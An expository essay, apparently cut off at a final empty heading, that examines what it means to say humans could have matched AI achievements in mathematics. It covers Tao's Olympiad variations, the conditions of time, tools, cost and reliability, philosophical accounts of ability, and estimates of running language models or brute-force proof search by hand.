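# Could humans have done it? How time, tools and resources decide comparisons of human and AI capability

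## The claim and the conditions it leaves open

People often judge what an artificial intelligence (AI) system has done by asking whether humans could have done the same. They ask this when a program wins at chess, writes software or proves a theorem, and the answer affects how they interpret news of AI progress and when they expect machines to overtake human workers. The question became more important in 2026, when AI systems solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, including a prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and, in November, the Riemann hypothesis.

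People often give one of two opposite answers when asked whether humans could have done what an AI did. The enough-time claim is that they could have, given enough time. The beyond-human claim is that they could not. Neither claim is true or false until the speaker specifies which humans, how many, with what training and tools, in how much time, at what cost and how reliably. Changing any one of these conditions can reverse the answer.

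### How people make the two claims

After OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result in September 2026, Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* said that AI companies had been driving their models towards "math no human can, faster than any human can", and had apparently succeeded. The phrase combines the claim that no human can do the mathematics at all with the much weaker claim that AI can do it faster. The weaker claim assumes that humans can do it, because otherwise there would be no human speed to compare.

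The word "superhuman" is just as loose. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) applies it to current systems' ability to solve open mathematical problems. In August, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had already called AI superhuman at advanced mathematics in the way that ordinary computers have long been superhuman at basic mathematics (*OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). Taken literally, that comparison is about speed and reliability, since a patient person with paper can add up the same column of figures as a shop's till.

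On the other side, the mathematician Timothy Gowers has made a guarded version of the claim that humans could have done it with enough time, in which the humans are experts and get some help. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* reports that Gowers sees a pattern in how experts react to AI's successes. They are amazed at first, then look more closely and find that the approach is not very new and that a person with the right expertise could have reached it after a small hint.

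The physicist David Deutsch goes much further. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argues that the only hardware limits on human thought are speed and memory, and that people can make up for both. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, for example, people can use that computer. Patel doubted that people can expand either speed or memory so easily. Under Deutsch's claim, humans may use any machine that anyone can build, presumably including the one whose achievement is in question. One could therefore accept his claim and reject Gowers's claim about a particular proof without contradiction.

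Some statements sound like the beyond-human claim but are weaker. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) calls the model "powerful enough to do what no human had done". Concluding that no human could have done it requires a further premise about why people failed. The mathematician Thomas Bloom offered a more ordinary reason for the failure in a comment reproduced in Logic Matters' *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs*. He said that several unlikely events had to coincide, beginning with a good mathematician spending significant time on the problem.

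### Tao's Olympiad

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal, on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for high-school students. That month Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote on the social network Mastodon that AI capability varies by several orders of magnitude with the resources and assistance a tool gets, and with how people report its results. He added that it is tempting to treat capability as a single quantity, so that a given task is either within reach or out of it. Mowshowitz quotes the thread at length in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*.

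He illustrated the point with human contestants. Each country sends six students and a team leader, who is often a professional mathematician. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems with only pen and paper. They may not talk to each other or to the leader, but they may ask the invigilators to clarify the wording of a problem.

Tao then changes the format. The students might get several days for each question, or they might still have four and a half hours by the official clock, but the leader puts them in an expensive, energy-intensive machine where months or years pass. The leader might rewrite the questions beforehand in a form the students find easier, or let them use calculators, computer algebra software, formal proof assistants (programs that check each step of a proof), textbooks and the internet. All six students might work on the same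 problem at once and share partial progress and dead ends. The leader might steer them towards promising approaches and step in when someone spends too long on a hopeless one.

Tao's last two changes affect what outsiders see. In the first, all six students give their solutions to the leader, who submits only the best one for each question. In the second, if no student has a satisfactory solution, the leader submits nothing and the team withdraws without anyone noting that it took part.

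In every version the students still produce the solutions, but Tao thinks a team that might not always reach bronze under standard conditions might reliably reach gold under some of the altered ones. A simple calculation makes this plausible. If each of the six students independently has a 20 per cent chance of solving a problem, and the leader can recognise a correct solution, the chance that at least one student solves it is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74 per cent. Real teammates tend to get stuck in the same places, so the gain would be smaller in practice. With silent withdrawal, a team reports only its successes, so its reported success rate is 100 per cent whatever its ability.

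In its 2025 announcement, quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, OpenAI said its model worked under "the same rules as human contestants": two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet. Those rules cover time and tools, but not how many attempts ran in parallel or how much computing they used. A time limit that constrains a student may barely constrain a data centre, which is the point of Tao's time machine. Google disclosed that its system explored several solutions in parallel and had a collection of good solutions to earlier problems, as well as general hints on the IMO. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* likened generating many solutions and keeping the best to having students work separately and then submit only one. It also quoted the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, as saying that the organisation could not validate how much computing was used,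 whether humans were involved or whether the results were reproducible.

Mowshowitz accepted Tao's objections as valid but thought they changed little. He replied that 99.99 per cent of high-school students would still almost always score zero if they had nearly all the advantages Tao described at once, excluding proof assistants, internet searches and very strong hints. He is probably right, but Tao was writing about contestants. Extra days and teamwork matter a great deal to contestants near the medal boundary, even though they hardly help ordinary teenagers, for whom the problems are far too hard.

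The silent withdrawal resembles how companies announced results a year later. When OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems in August 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) remarked on his blog that there was no information on how many problems the company had spent similar sums on without solving them. On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 more problems. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Henry Wilton complained that the company had shared neither how it selected the problems nor how often it failed. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the number of problems posed at about 4,000. That gives a success rate of about 9 per cent, or about 6 per cent counting only the results that OpenAI presents as full solutions. Even 6 per cent is remarkable for a list of major open problems, but nobody has the matching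 figure for mathematicians, who seldom publish their failed attempts.

### The conditions written out

A claim about human ability is complete when it has this form:

> A group of *n* people from population *P*, with training *B* and tools *K*, completes task *T* within time *t* and cost *c* with probability at least *p*.

An everyday example shows what each letter means. Suppose the task, *T*, is to get an upright piano from the street to a third-floor flat. One person cannot do it but four perhaps can, so the number of people, *n*, matters. *P* is the group the four come from, which could be passers-by or athletes. *B* is what they have learnt beforehand, since the same four passers-by do better after a morning's instruction in lifting. *K* is the equipment, which might be bare hands, straps or a crane, though with a crane it is less clear that the people are doing the lifting. The household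 may allow an afternoon, *t*, and a few hundred pounds, *c*. The required reliability, *p*, matters because a crew that delivers nine pianos out of ten intact meets a 90% standard but not a 99% one. *T* also needs careful definition, since it may or may not require the piano to be in tune when it arrives.

Tao's variations fit the same form:

| Letter | Condition | Official Olympiad | Tao's variations |
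|---|---|---|---|
| *n* | number of people | one contestant working alone | six working together |
| *P* | population | high-school students chosen by their countries | the same students, with a leader who gives hints |
| *B* | training | whatever each contestant brings | no change |
| *K* | tools | pen and paper | calculators, algebra software, proof assistants, textbooks, internet |
| *T* | task | six problems in the official wording | the same problems, rewritten to suit the students |
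| *t* | time | four and a half hours for three problems | several days for each problem, or years inside a machine |
| *c* | cost | no stated limit | the expense of running the machine |
| *p* | success rate | every contestant's score counts | best of six; failures go unreported |

The hints are hard to classify because they resemble a tool but come from a professional mathematician, so a team that receives them no longer consists only of high-school students. Gowers's "small hint" raises the same difficulty, because a hint can contain most of the idea or very little of it.

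More of one condition can also make up for less of another. More people may need less time, and money buys tools and helpers, so a claim that fixes only one or two conditions leaves the others free to compensate. People most often forget cost on the human side. Mowshowitz quotes the statistician Nate Silver, who asked in August 2026 how the AI results compared with what human mathematicians would have produced on the same budget and with strong incentives to concentrate on proofs.

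All eight letters apply to the AI as well. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that in a June 2026 test on research problems, mathematicians reduced *t* by giving the AI systems 24 hours instead of the week allowed in an earlier round. They also ran every query themselves, which let them see what help the systems got. Previously, the computing had happened behind the scenes at AI firms.

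### What would prove either claim

Fix every condition except time, and write *F*(*t*) for the probability that the group completes the task within time *t*. *F* never falls as *t* grows, because whoever finishes within a week has also finished within a year. The enough-time claim is then

> there is some *t* for which *F*(*t*) ≥ *p*,

and the beyond-human claim, in its strong sense, is

> for every *t*, *F*(*t*) < *p*.

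The enough-time claim and the strong beyond-human claim are exact denials of each other, so once the conditions are in place, one of them must be true. A single human success, after however long, would show that some *t* was enough, which would prove the first claim and refute the second. No record of failure, however long, can settle the question the other way. Eighty years without a disproof of Erdős's conjecture are evidence about *F* at eighty years, for the people who tried and the effort they put in, and a defender of the enough-time claim can always reply that ninety might have been enough.

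Whether one success proves the enough-time claim depends on *p*. It does if "could" means only that success had some chance. If "could" means "could, more often than not", somebody has to count successes over repeated attempts. An open problem does not allow that, because after the first solution the next group can read the answer. Gowers's version is easier to test than most, because an experimenter could give the small hint to experts who had not seen the AI's proof and count how many found the argument.

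A claim that humans could not do a task might rest on the amount of work involved rather than on a record of failure. Deutsch himself gives the example of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. He says that many instances would take people longer than the age of the universe. But this argument still sets a limit on *t*, though a very high one, so it proves a weaker claim than "no amount of time would do".

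People can investigate a beyond-human claim if it sets an ordinary limit on human time and resources. The claim "Ten specialists with a good library could not have found this proof within a year" may be false, but a year's trial with specialists who do not know the proof would provide evidence for or against it. Anyone who wants evidence for a beyond-human claim has to accept a limit of this kind and defend the choice of ten specialists and a year.

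### What "human-level" leaves open

Definitions of human-level AI have the same gaps. *Human-Level AI* (2014), a reference page from the research group AI Impacts, starts from AI that can reproduce roughly everything a human can do. AI Impacts then asks whether a system that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year would count, or whether it must be as cheap as a person. It finds human level at any cost relevant to how people will respond to such a system and whether the system could use illicit means to gather resources and cause destruction, and human level at human cost relevant to the labour market and rapid economic growth. AI may reach human level at any cost well before it does so at human cost, but AI Impacts thinks it is hard to say how long before.

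The page also asks whether machines would have reproduced what hairdressers do if they replaced every hairdresser and gave slightly worse haircuts for much less money. The comparison also depends on which human sets the level. AI Impacts' *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022) points out that no single brain matches the best human brain at every task. A machine that matched the best person at everything would therefore be far more capable than anyone who has ever lived, while one that matched the average person at everything would be worse than the specialists in every trade.

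AI Impacts used a tighter definition in its 2016 and 2022 surveys of AI experts, under which high-level machine intelligence exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to disregard tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to think about feasibility rather than adoption. The definition requires machines to cost less than human workers and to work without human help, but it does not specify which tools the workers may use. They already use spreadsheets, search engines and, by now, AI systems. The bar is low in many trades if workers must give up all of these. If they keep them all, the machine has to beat a person using a machine of the same kind, which could remain out of reach long after machines had overtaken everyone working without one.

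## What it means to say that a person can do something

A claim about human ability needs so many conditions because the word "can" has no fixed meaning. The philosopher David Lewis, in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976), proposed that something can happen if it is compatible with certain facts. Context determines which facts count, though sometimes not precisely enough to give a definite answer.

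Lewis says that an ape cannot speak Finnish, because its larynx and nervous system rule it out. His own do not, so in that sense he can speak Finnish. But he has never learnt the language, so in another sense he cannot, and he warns the reader not to take him to Helsinki as an interpreter. The two answers differ only because the second also takes his lack of training into account.

The paper's main example is a time traveller, Tim, who goes back to 1920 and, one winter day in 1921, lies in wait to shoot his grandfather. Tim has a good rifle, plenty of practice and a clear shot from twenty yards, so by ordinary standards he can do it. But the grandfather died in bed in 1957, and killing him in 1921 is incompatible with that, so Tim cannot do it. Lewis holds that both answers are true, each relative to its own set of facts. He thinks a speaker may reasonably use either set but has to choose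 one, and that it is a mistake to waver between them and then claim to have found a contradiction.

People who make the enough-time claim and people who make the beyond-human claim can both be right, because they often hold different facts fixed. Someone who says that people could have found a proof may be holding fixed only what human brains are like, while someone who says they could not may also be holding fixed the specialists' training, the methods they knew and the hours they had.

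Adding facts to the list can remove abilities but never add them, because an action compatible with a long list is also compatible with any shorter list drawn from it. Defenders of the enough-time claim therefore tend to shorten the list, and opponents tend to lengthen it. Giving people a new tool can add abilities, because it replaces one fact (they lack the tool) with another (they have it).

Some facts do not belong among those we hold fixed when we ask what a person can do. Lewis describes a fatalist who argues that Lewis cannot vote Republican next autumn, because it was already true in 1548 that he would not. If such facts counted, nobody could do anything except what they actually do. Someone who says "No human proved it, so no human could have" makes the same mistake if they treat the failure itself as a fixed fact.

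Hindsight causes the opposite error. An expert who has just read an AI's proof may wrongly judge that a colleague could have found it, because people are not good at setting aside what they have just learned.

### "In view of"

The linguist Angelika Kratzer proposed in *What 'Must' and 'Can' Must and Can Mean* (1977) that both words come with a phrase beginning "in view of", which speakers usually leave out. Menéndez-Benito's course notes *Special Topics in Linguistics* (2007) illustrate this with three sentences about a man called John, in which "must" keeps the same meaning and only the background changes. In view of the evidence, John must have been the murderer. In view of the law, he must go to jail. In view of the present state of his nose, he must sneeze.

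Write *H* for the set of facts held fixed. In Kratzer's preliminary definitions,

> "It must be that *A*" is true if *A* follows logically from *H*, and
>
> "It can be that *A*" is true if *A* is logically compatible with *H*.

The definitions fail when the items in *H* contradict one another. Everything follows from a contradiction and nothing is compatible with one, so "must" would be true of everything and "can" of nothing. Kratzer tries to fix this in the second part of the paper. Comparisons with AI can have the same problem. Suppose researchers ask what programmers can do with their normal tools and without AI. If a programmer's normal tools include AI, no working day meets both conditions, and the researchers have to drop one of them before the question has a sensible answer.

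### Having the skill and being able to use it now

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) uses the example of a trained tennis player to distinguish general from specific ability. She has the specific ability to serve when she is at the service line with a racket and a ball, because she has everything she needs to serve. If she is miles from any court and has no racket, she keeps the general ability because she still has the skill, but she can't use it there.

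Lewis has neither kind of ability to speak Finnish, only the capacity to learn it. People who say that humans could have solved a problem may have any of three situations in mind. A mathematician from another field might need five years to learn the necessary theory. A specialist might know the theory but have a full teaching load. Another specialist might be working on the problem with a free year ahead. Thomas Bloom's explanation for why Erdős's conjecture stood so long is that a good mathematician first had to spend significant time on it. This suggests that the general ability may have existed for years while hardly anyone was in a position to use it.

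General abilities also differ in the range of circumstances they cover. A player who can serve only in still air on a well-kept court has what the philosopher Simon Kittle calls a local ability. Gowers's expert, who finds the argument after a small hint, has a local ability too. How useful that ability is depends on how often such hints turn up without someone who already knows the answer providing them.

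### Luck and copying

Compatibility with the facts may be too weak a test. Garrett objects in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"* (2026) that speaking Finnish is logically compatible with never having learnt it, and that even an ape's speaking Finnish breaks no law of logic. One could reply by also holding the laws of nature fixed, though Garrett thinks that any reading other than logical compatibility would make Lewis's theory too unwieldy. This would rule out the ape's speaking Finnish but not quite the untaught person's, because no law of nature prevents someone from making the sounds of a Finnish sentence by accident.

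A written proof is a finite string of symbols, and anyone who can hold a pen can write each of them. So a child could physically write out a correct proof of a theorem that nobody has proved. If the proof has 10,000 characters from an alphabet of 100, a child choosing characters at random has one chance in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ of producing it per attempt. That chance is greater than zero, but nobody would say that the child can prove the theorem.

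The philosopher Anthony Kenny, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concluded that doing something does not show that one is able to do it. His example was a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime and cannot repeat it. He also noted that he could pick a card that was either red or black on request, but could not pick a red one on request, or a black one. Similarly, someone who knows no mathematics can write down either a conjecture or its negation, one of which is true, but cannot write down the true one on request.

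Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe an imaginary program, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and chooses each piece of text at random. UNIFORM has some chance of writing anything a language model writes. Yet they think it obvious that UNIFORM can do very few things.

A person can find a proof if they can reach it with some reliability from what people knew beforehand. Reliability alone is not enough, because a typist who copies a proof out of a journal gets it right every time without discovering anything. The task description in a comparison therefore has to include the starting point.

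### Would they succeed if they tried?

Many philosophers have tied ability to trying. According to the conditional analysis,

> a person can do *A* if and only if they would do *A* if they tried.

The definition explains why someone who is sitting still can walk. It also fits how people defend the enough-time claim, by saying that mathematicians would have solved the problem if they had really tried. But the definition has well-known counterexamples in both directions.

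The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined a man who has a pathological aversion to red sweets, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but he cannot bring himself to choose, so the conditional is true even though he is unable to take a sweet. The other counterexample is a good golfer who misses an easy putt. She tried and failed, so it is false that she would have holed it if she had tried, although she is well able to hole such putts. A defender can reply that she lacked only the specific ability on that occasion, but this does not answer Lehrer's example. Some philosophers have replaced the conditional with a disposition to succeed when trying, but Vetter and Jaster, in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (2017), show that this version has some of the same problems.

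In 2017 Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues proposed a different repair, in which a person can do *A* if there is some "practically available" action such that, if they try to do that action, they do *A*. In cases of discovery, the verdict depends on what counts as practically available. For every locked safe there is a sequence of turns that opens it, and I could make each turn. Likewise, for every provable theorem there is a sequence of keystrokes that prints a proof. If these sequences count as practically available, anyone can open any safe and prove any provable theorem. If they do not, it must be because the person has no way to pick out the right one, and that is the ability the definition was supposed to explain. Mandelkern and colleagues do not explain practical availability in more basic terms.

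The golfer's case is easier to explain if ability is defined by a success rate. In simplified form, Romy Jaster's "success view" is that a person has the ability to do something if they do it in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to. On this view, a golfer who holes 95 putts out of 100 can hole them, even on the day she misses. A darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime does not have the ability to hit it. The required proportion is the *p* in the form for a complete claim, and the other letters specify which situations are relevant.

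Because the rate counts only situations in which the person intends to succeed, it has to be kept apart from how often people try:

> P(success) = P(try) × P(success, given that they try).

How long a problem stays unsolved depends on how often capable people try it and how likely they are to succeed, but a claim about ability concerns only their likelihood of success. Suppose that each year there is a 5 per cent chance that a capable group makes a serious attempt on a problem, and that 40 per cent of such attempts succeed. The chance of a solution each year is then 2 per cent. If the years are independent, the problem has a 0.98⁸⁰ chance, or about one in five, of staying open for eighty years, even though a serious attempt would have a 40 per cent chance of solving it. Nobody knows the real figures for Erdős's conjecture. A long wait for a solution is much stronger evidence that a problem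 is difficult if many strong people worked on it than if most of them left it alone.

### Carrying the idea over to machines

Harding and Sharadin adapt the conditional analysis to AI. They hold that a model can do something if there are some background conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it "tries". These conditions include the wording of the prompt and the method for choosing each next word. They put "tries" in quotation marks to avoid assuming that a model has a will. They count a model as trying to do a task when that is the best explanation of its output.

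They propose a behavioural test with two parts. The output should change when the task changes, and stay the same when only the wording changes. Suppose a user asks a model for 23 + 34 and it answers 57. If the model is adding, its answer should change when the user replaces 23 with 24, and remain 57 when the user writes "plus" instead of "+". A model told to always say 57 fails the first part. One told to give a random number between 50 and 60 might say 57 by luck, but it would probably fail the second. The evaluator discards the outputs that fail and measures success on the rest.

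The test is meant to catch coincidences. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man called Kevin who reliably tells Ming vases from forgeries, but only because he has memorised the labels of these particular vases, or because the forgeries happen to be in worse condition. Similarly, BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers found that three shortcuts largely explained the score, including accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. BERT did worse on examples the researchers built to defeat these shortcuts.

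In Harding and Sharadin's view, training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly lowers how often it tries to produce hate speech, for example, and leaves its ability to do so in place. If the training worked so well that no prompt could ever get the model to try, the case would resemble Lehrer's example of the sweets. Harding and Sharadin would want to say that the model had lost the ability, although it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. They suggest using the idea of practically available actions for such cases, but the difficulty with that idea would apply here too.

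Harding and Sharadin recommend testing each model under the conditions in which it does best. The same prompt can suit one model and hamper another, so identical conditions do not guarantee a fair test of ability. By that standard, giving students and an AI the same four and a half hours at the Mathematical Olympiad does not settle which of them is more able, since the students might do far better with a week. But anyone who may search for the best conditions can keep adding hints until the subject succeeds. Harding and Sharadin rule out conditions in which a model merely repeats information from the prompt. This would exclude a hint containing the whole proof, but it is unclear whether it would exclude a hint containing a third of it. They treat what a person can do by using a model as a separate question and leave it for other work.

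Some machine-learning researchers now build reliability into their definitions of capability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by a model's chance of solving them within a computing budget. A correct answer is effectively impossible below one threshold, and the model has a stable capability above a second, higher one. The model sometimes solves tasks that fall between the two. The higher threshold is meant to exclude "lucky guesses". *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar test items, and treats a single failed item as "an observation rather than a diagnosis".

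These definitions work well for addition, where an evaluator can set a thousand similar sums. They are harder to apply to an open problem in mathematics, which is a single item. Harding and Sharadin themselves list novel mathematical discovery among the capabilities that ready-made tests may not suit. To say how reliably people would solve such a problem, an evaluator has to decide which other problems are similar enough to count, and specialists may disagree about that.

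### Is the choice of facts arbitrary?

If "can" depends on which facts a speaker has in mind, people may seem able to make any claim about human ability true by choosing suitable facts. A related doubt, raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that it seems implausible for a person's abilities to depend on the interests of whoever is talking about them.

The truth of a claim about ability need not depend on the speaker's interests. The encyclopedia's example is Jane, who is physically able to ride a bicycle but whose bicycle somebody has stolen. She can ride it in view of her physical condition, but not in view of the theft. A speaker chooses which of these questions to ask based on their interests, but those interests don't change either answer. Similarly, the claim that "ten specialists with a good library and no AI would find this proof within a year at least half the time"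 is true or false whoever makes it, even if nobody runs the trial. Such a claim can be about a group as well as a single person.

The wavering that Lewis warned about can make a bad argument look sound. Someone might say that humans could have found a proof, meaning only that nothing in the human brain rules it out, and conclude that the AI saved mathematicians little work. That conclusion depends on a different claim, about what working mathematicians would have found in the next few years. Someone else might say that no human could have found the proof in a week and conclude that it is beyond human understanding. That doesn't follow, because a student may understand in an afternoon a proof that took ten years to find.

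We still have to choose which facts to hold fixed and how high to set *p*, and the purpose of the comparison narrows both choices. A university deciding whether to pay for researchers or for computing needs to hold salaries and working hours fixed, while a psychologist studying the limits of human thought can ignore them. Harding and Sharadin point out that for a harmful ability, such as producing hate speech, even one situation in which a model does it may be a concern. Bridge design needs a high *p*, because an engineer whose bridges stand only half the time is useless. For an open mathematical problem, one success in a hundred attempts could be well worth having, provided that someone can check the proofs to find the correct one.

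## What humans could do with unlimited time

A person with unlimited time and paper, who never tired or made a mistake, could carry out any calculation that a computer can. So if a comparison with AI ignores time, memory and error, then for every text an AI has produced, it is true that a human could have produced it with enough time. The same would be true of a shopping list and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the claim cannot help anyone judge how impressive either is.

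### Paper, pencil and rubber

Alan Turing, who worked out the theory of the computer in the 1930s, wrote in a 1948 report called *Intelligent Machinery* that a man with paper, pencil and eraser, "subject to strict discipline", is in effect a universal machine. Such a machine can do the work of any other computing machine, given the right instructions. Turing tried this himself with rules for playing chess that he and the economist David Champernowne had written. He had no computer that could run the rules, so in 1952 he played a game by working out every move by hand. He lost the game, and each move took him about half an hour.

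The same is possible with a modern AI. A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and instructions for multiplying and adding them. Where the program makes a random choice, a person can roll dice. A schoolchild could do any single step, and a person who did all the steps in order would end up with a text that the machine might have printed. So *F*(*t*), the probability of finishing within time *t*, reaches 1 once *t* is long enough, and the strong beyond-human claim is false.

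This argument has few exceptions. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop running, so an AI cannot do that either. People can still fail at tasks that include a deadline, such as speed chess or steering a car, because the right move is useless if it comes too late. The argument also covers only tasks whose inputs and outputs are symbols, which excludes physical tasks such as carrying a piano.

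### Running a language model by hand

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every parameter the model uses. Ten seconds per operation is a generous assumption for a person working by hand. In Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, an imaginary respondent takes about thirty seconds to add 34957 to 70764, and gives 105621 instead of 105721.

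The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters. One token therefore takes

> 124,000,000 × 2 × 10 seconds ≈ 2.5 billion seconds ≈ 79 years.

Someone who began at birth and never slept would produce about one token in a lifetime. They would also need 248,000 pages just to hold the parameters, at 500 numbers to a page.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. One person working by hand would need about 23,000 years to compute a single token. An answer of 10,000 tokens would take about 230 million years, which is roughly how long ago the first dinosaurs lived. Dividing the work among many people would shorten the wait but not reduce the total work.

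### Trying every text in turn

Running a model by hand requires the model. A person who has never heard of AI could use a much simpler method to find proofs, provided that the proofs are in a formal language such as Lean, in which checking each step is mechanical:

1. Write down every text one character long, in alphabetical order, then every text two characters long, and so on.
2. Check whether each text is a correct proof of the theorem.
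3. Stop at the first one that is.

If the theorem has a proof, it is somewhere on the list, so the search will reach it. Searching for a disproof too takes only one more check per text. But Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. The search would never end for one of those statements, and the searcher would have no general way to tell.

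The random scribbler of the previous section had only a tiny chance of writing out a proof, whereas this method is certain to find one if it exists. The difficulty is the length of the list. With an alphabet of 50 characters, the number of texts exactly 1,000 characters long, about half a page, is

> 50¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10¹⁶⁹⁹.

A computer that had tested a billion billion texts every second since the Big Bang would have checked about one in 10¹⁶⁶³ of the possible half-page texts. Most proofs of interest are much longer than half a page, especially in a formal language.

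Mathematicians avoid this by never considering most of the list. Suppose that a proof needs twenty decisions and that testing each complete sequence takes an hour. Someone who sees five plausible options for every decision has 5²⁰ sequences to test, which would take about 11 billion years. Someone whose judgement narrows each decision to two options has 2²⁰ sequences, which would take about 120 years. A hint that settled ten of those decisions would cut the time to about six weeks. These numbers are invented, but they show why Gowers's "small hint" can matter so much, and why much of a mathematician's skill is in ruling out options without testing them.

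As the text gets longer, the work also grows much faster for a blind search than for a calculation by hand. Ten extra tokens add slightly more than ten times the work of one token to the hand calculation, because each new token requires calculating over a longer text, while ten extra characters make a blind search about 10¹⁷ times longer.

### Mistakes

So far the person at the desk has never made a mistake. If each step goes wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others, the chance of completing *N* steps without a mistake is

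> (1 − *e*)ᴺ.

Someone who makes an average of one error per thousand steps has a 37 per cent chance of completing a thousand steps without error, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of completing ten thousand. Producing one GPT-2 token takes 248 million steps, and even at one error per million, the chance of completing them all correctly is about 1 in 10¹⁰⁸. A person running a language model doesn't need to be that accurate, since a small error in one number will usually leave the next token unchanged. In other calculations, one wrong figure can make everything after it wrong.

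The English amateur mathematician William Shanks found this out, or rather, he never did. Shanks calculated pi with a formula that John Machin had found by 1706 and used to work out 100 decimal places,

> π/4 = 4 arctan(1/5) − arctan(1/239),

where arctan *x* = *x* − *x*³/3 + *x*⁵/5 − *x*⁷/7 + …, so that the whole job consists of dividing, adding and subtracting very long decimals. Hayes (2014), in American Scientist's *Pencil, Paper, and Pi*, calls Shanks one of the finest computers of the Victorian era, when a computer was a person. Shanks began in 1850 and came back to the task at intervals for more than twenty years. For arctan(1/5) alone he worked out 506 terms to 709 decimal places each. Hayes estimates that adding up just the positive terms in a single sum would have meant almost 180,000 digits on a sheet two metres wide and one metre high. A person who gets one digit in 100,000 wrong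 has about a 17 per cent chance of completing a sum of that size correctly.

Shanks published 707 decimal places of pi in 1873. In 1944 D. F. Ferguson found that his own calculation disagreed with Shanks's at the 528th place. According to MacTutor's *William Shanks*, an entry in the University of St Andrews' history of mathematics archive, Shanks had left out two terms. This made the last 180 places worthless, and nobody had noticed for some seventy years.

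Ferguson had used a different formula, with arctangents of 1/4, 1/20 and 1/1985, and the disagreement remained after he rechecked his work. John Wrench and Levi Smith then recalculated pi with Machin's own formula and confirmed Ferguson's result, according to MacTutor. By 1949 the electronic computer ENIAC had calculated pi to 2,000 places.

A person can reduce errors by repeating each step and keeping the majority answer. If they make a mistake once in a thousand steps (*e* = 0.001) and their mistakes are independent, doing every step three times cuts the error rate to about 3*e*², or three in a million. Doing every step seven times cuts it to about 35*e*⁴, or 3.5 in a hundred billion, which gives a 99 per cent chance of getting all 248 million steps for the GPT-2 token right. The work would then take about 550 years instead of 79. Longer calculations need more repetitions per step, but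 the number grows slowly, so the enough-time claim still holds in principle despite human error.

That conclusion depends on the slips being independent, and often they are not. Someone who misreads an instruction will misread it every time and give the same wrong answer all seven times. Ferguson's use of a different formula was a better check than repeating Shanks's calculation, because the new formula had no step matching the one Shanks left out.

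### Does following the rules count as doing the task?

Someone who spends millions of years running a model by hand may end up with a correct proof and no idea what it is about. The philosopher John Searle described a similar situation in 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the person uses the rules to choose characters to send back. The answers are so good that everyone outside thinks a Chinese speaker is in the room.

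Searle was arguing against what he called strong AI, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains as the view that a suitably programmed computer can literally understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives his narrower conclusion that a program may make a computer appear to understand language without producing any real understanding. But the argument is at least as much a problem for the claim that humans could have done the same work with enough time. If the person in the room does not understand Chinese, then a person running the model by hand does not understand the proof, and "humans could have done it" means only that humans could have written the proof down.

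The systems reply to Searle is that the whole system of person, rules and notes understands Chinese even though the person does not. Searle responded that the person could memorise all the rules, so that the whole system was in their head, and still not understand a word. Defenders of the reply can say that the memorised program would then be a second system in the same head. Whoever is right, the reply gives little support to crediting humans. If the whole system proved the theorem, the AI's parameters are most of what distinguishes that system from any other person with a pencil.

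Other critics have objected to the room's speed. Daniel Dennett argued that intelligence depends on thinking fast enough to be of use, and that we should not trust our intuitions about a room that would take ages to produce a greeting. Paul and Patricia Churchland compared the argument to that of a man who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves, when he is only waving the magnet too slowly to produce visible light. The objection is good for conversation, where a reply that takes 79 years is useless. It is weaker for mathematics, since a proof that took a thousand years is just as valid.

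So a hand calculation counts if the task is to produce a correct proof, but not if it is to discover or understand one. Whether it counts also depends on where the rules came from. A person who also has to make the rule book must repeat the training, which takes about six operations per active parameter for every token of training text. DeepSeek trained its model, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. Doing that by hand would take about 10¹⁸ years, or about 75 million times the age of the universe, and the person would still be relying on text that other people had written.

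### Ideas that people might never have

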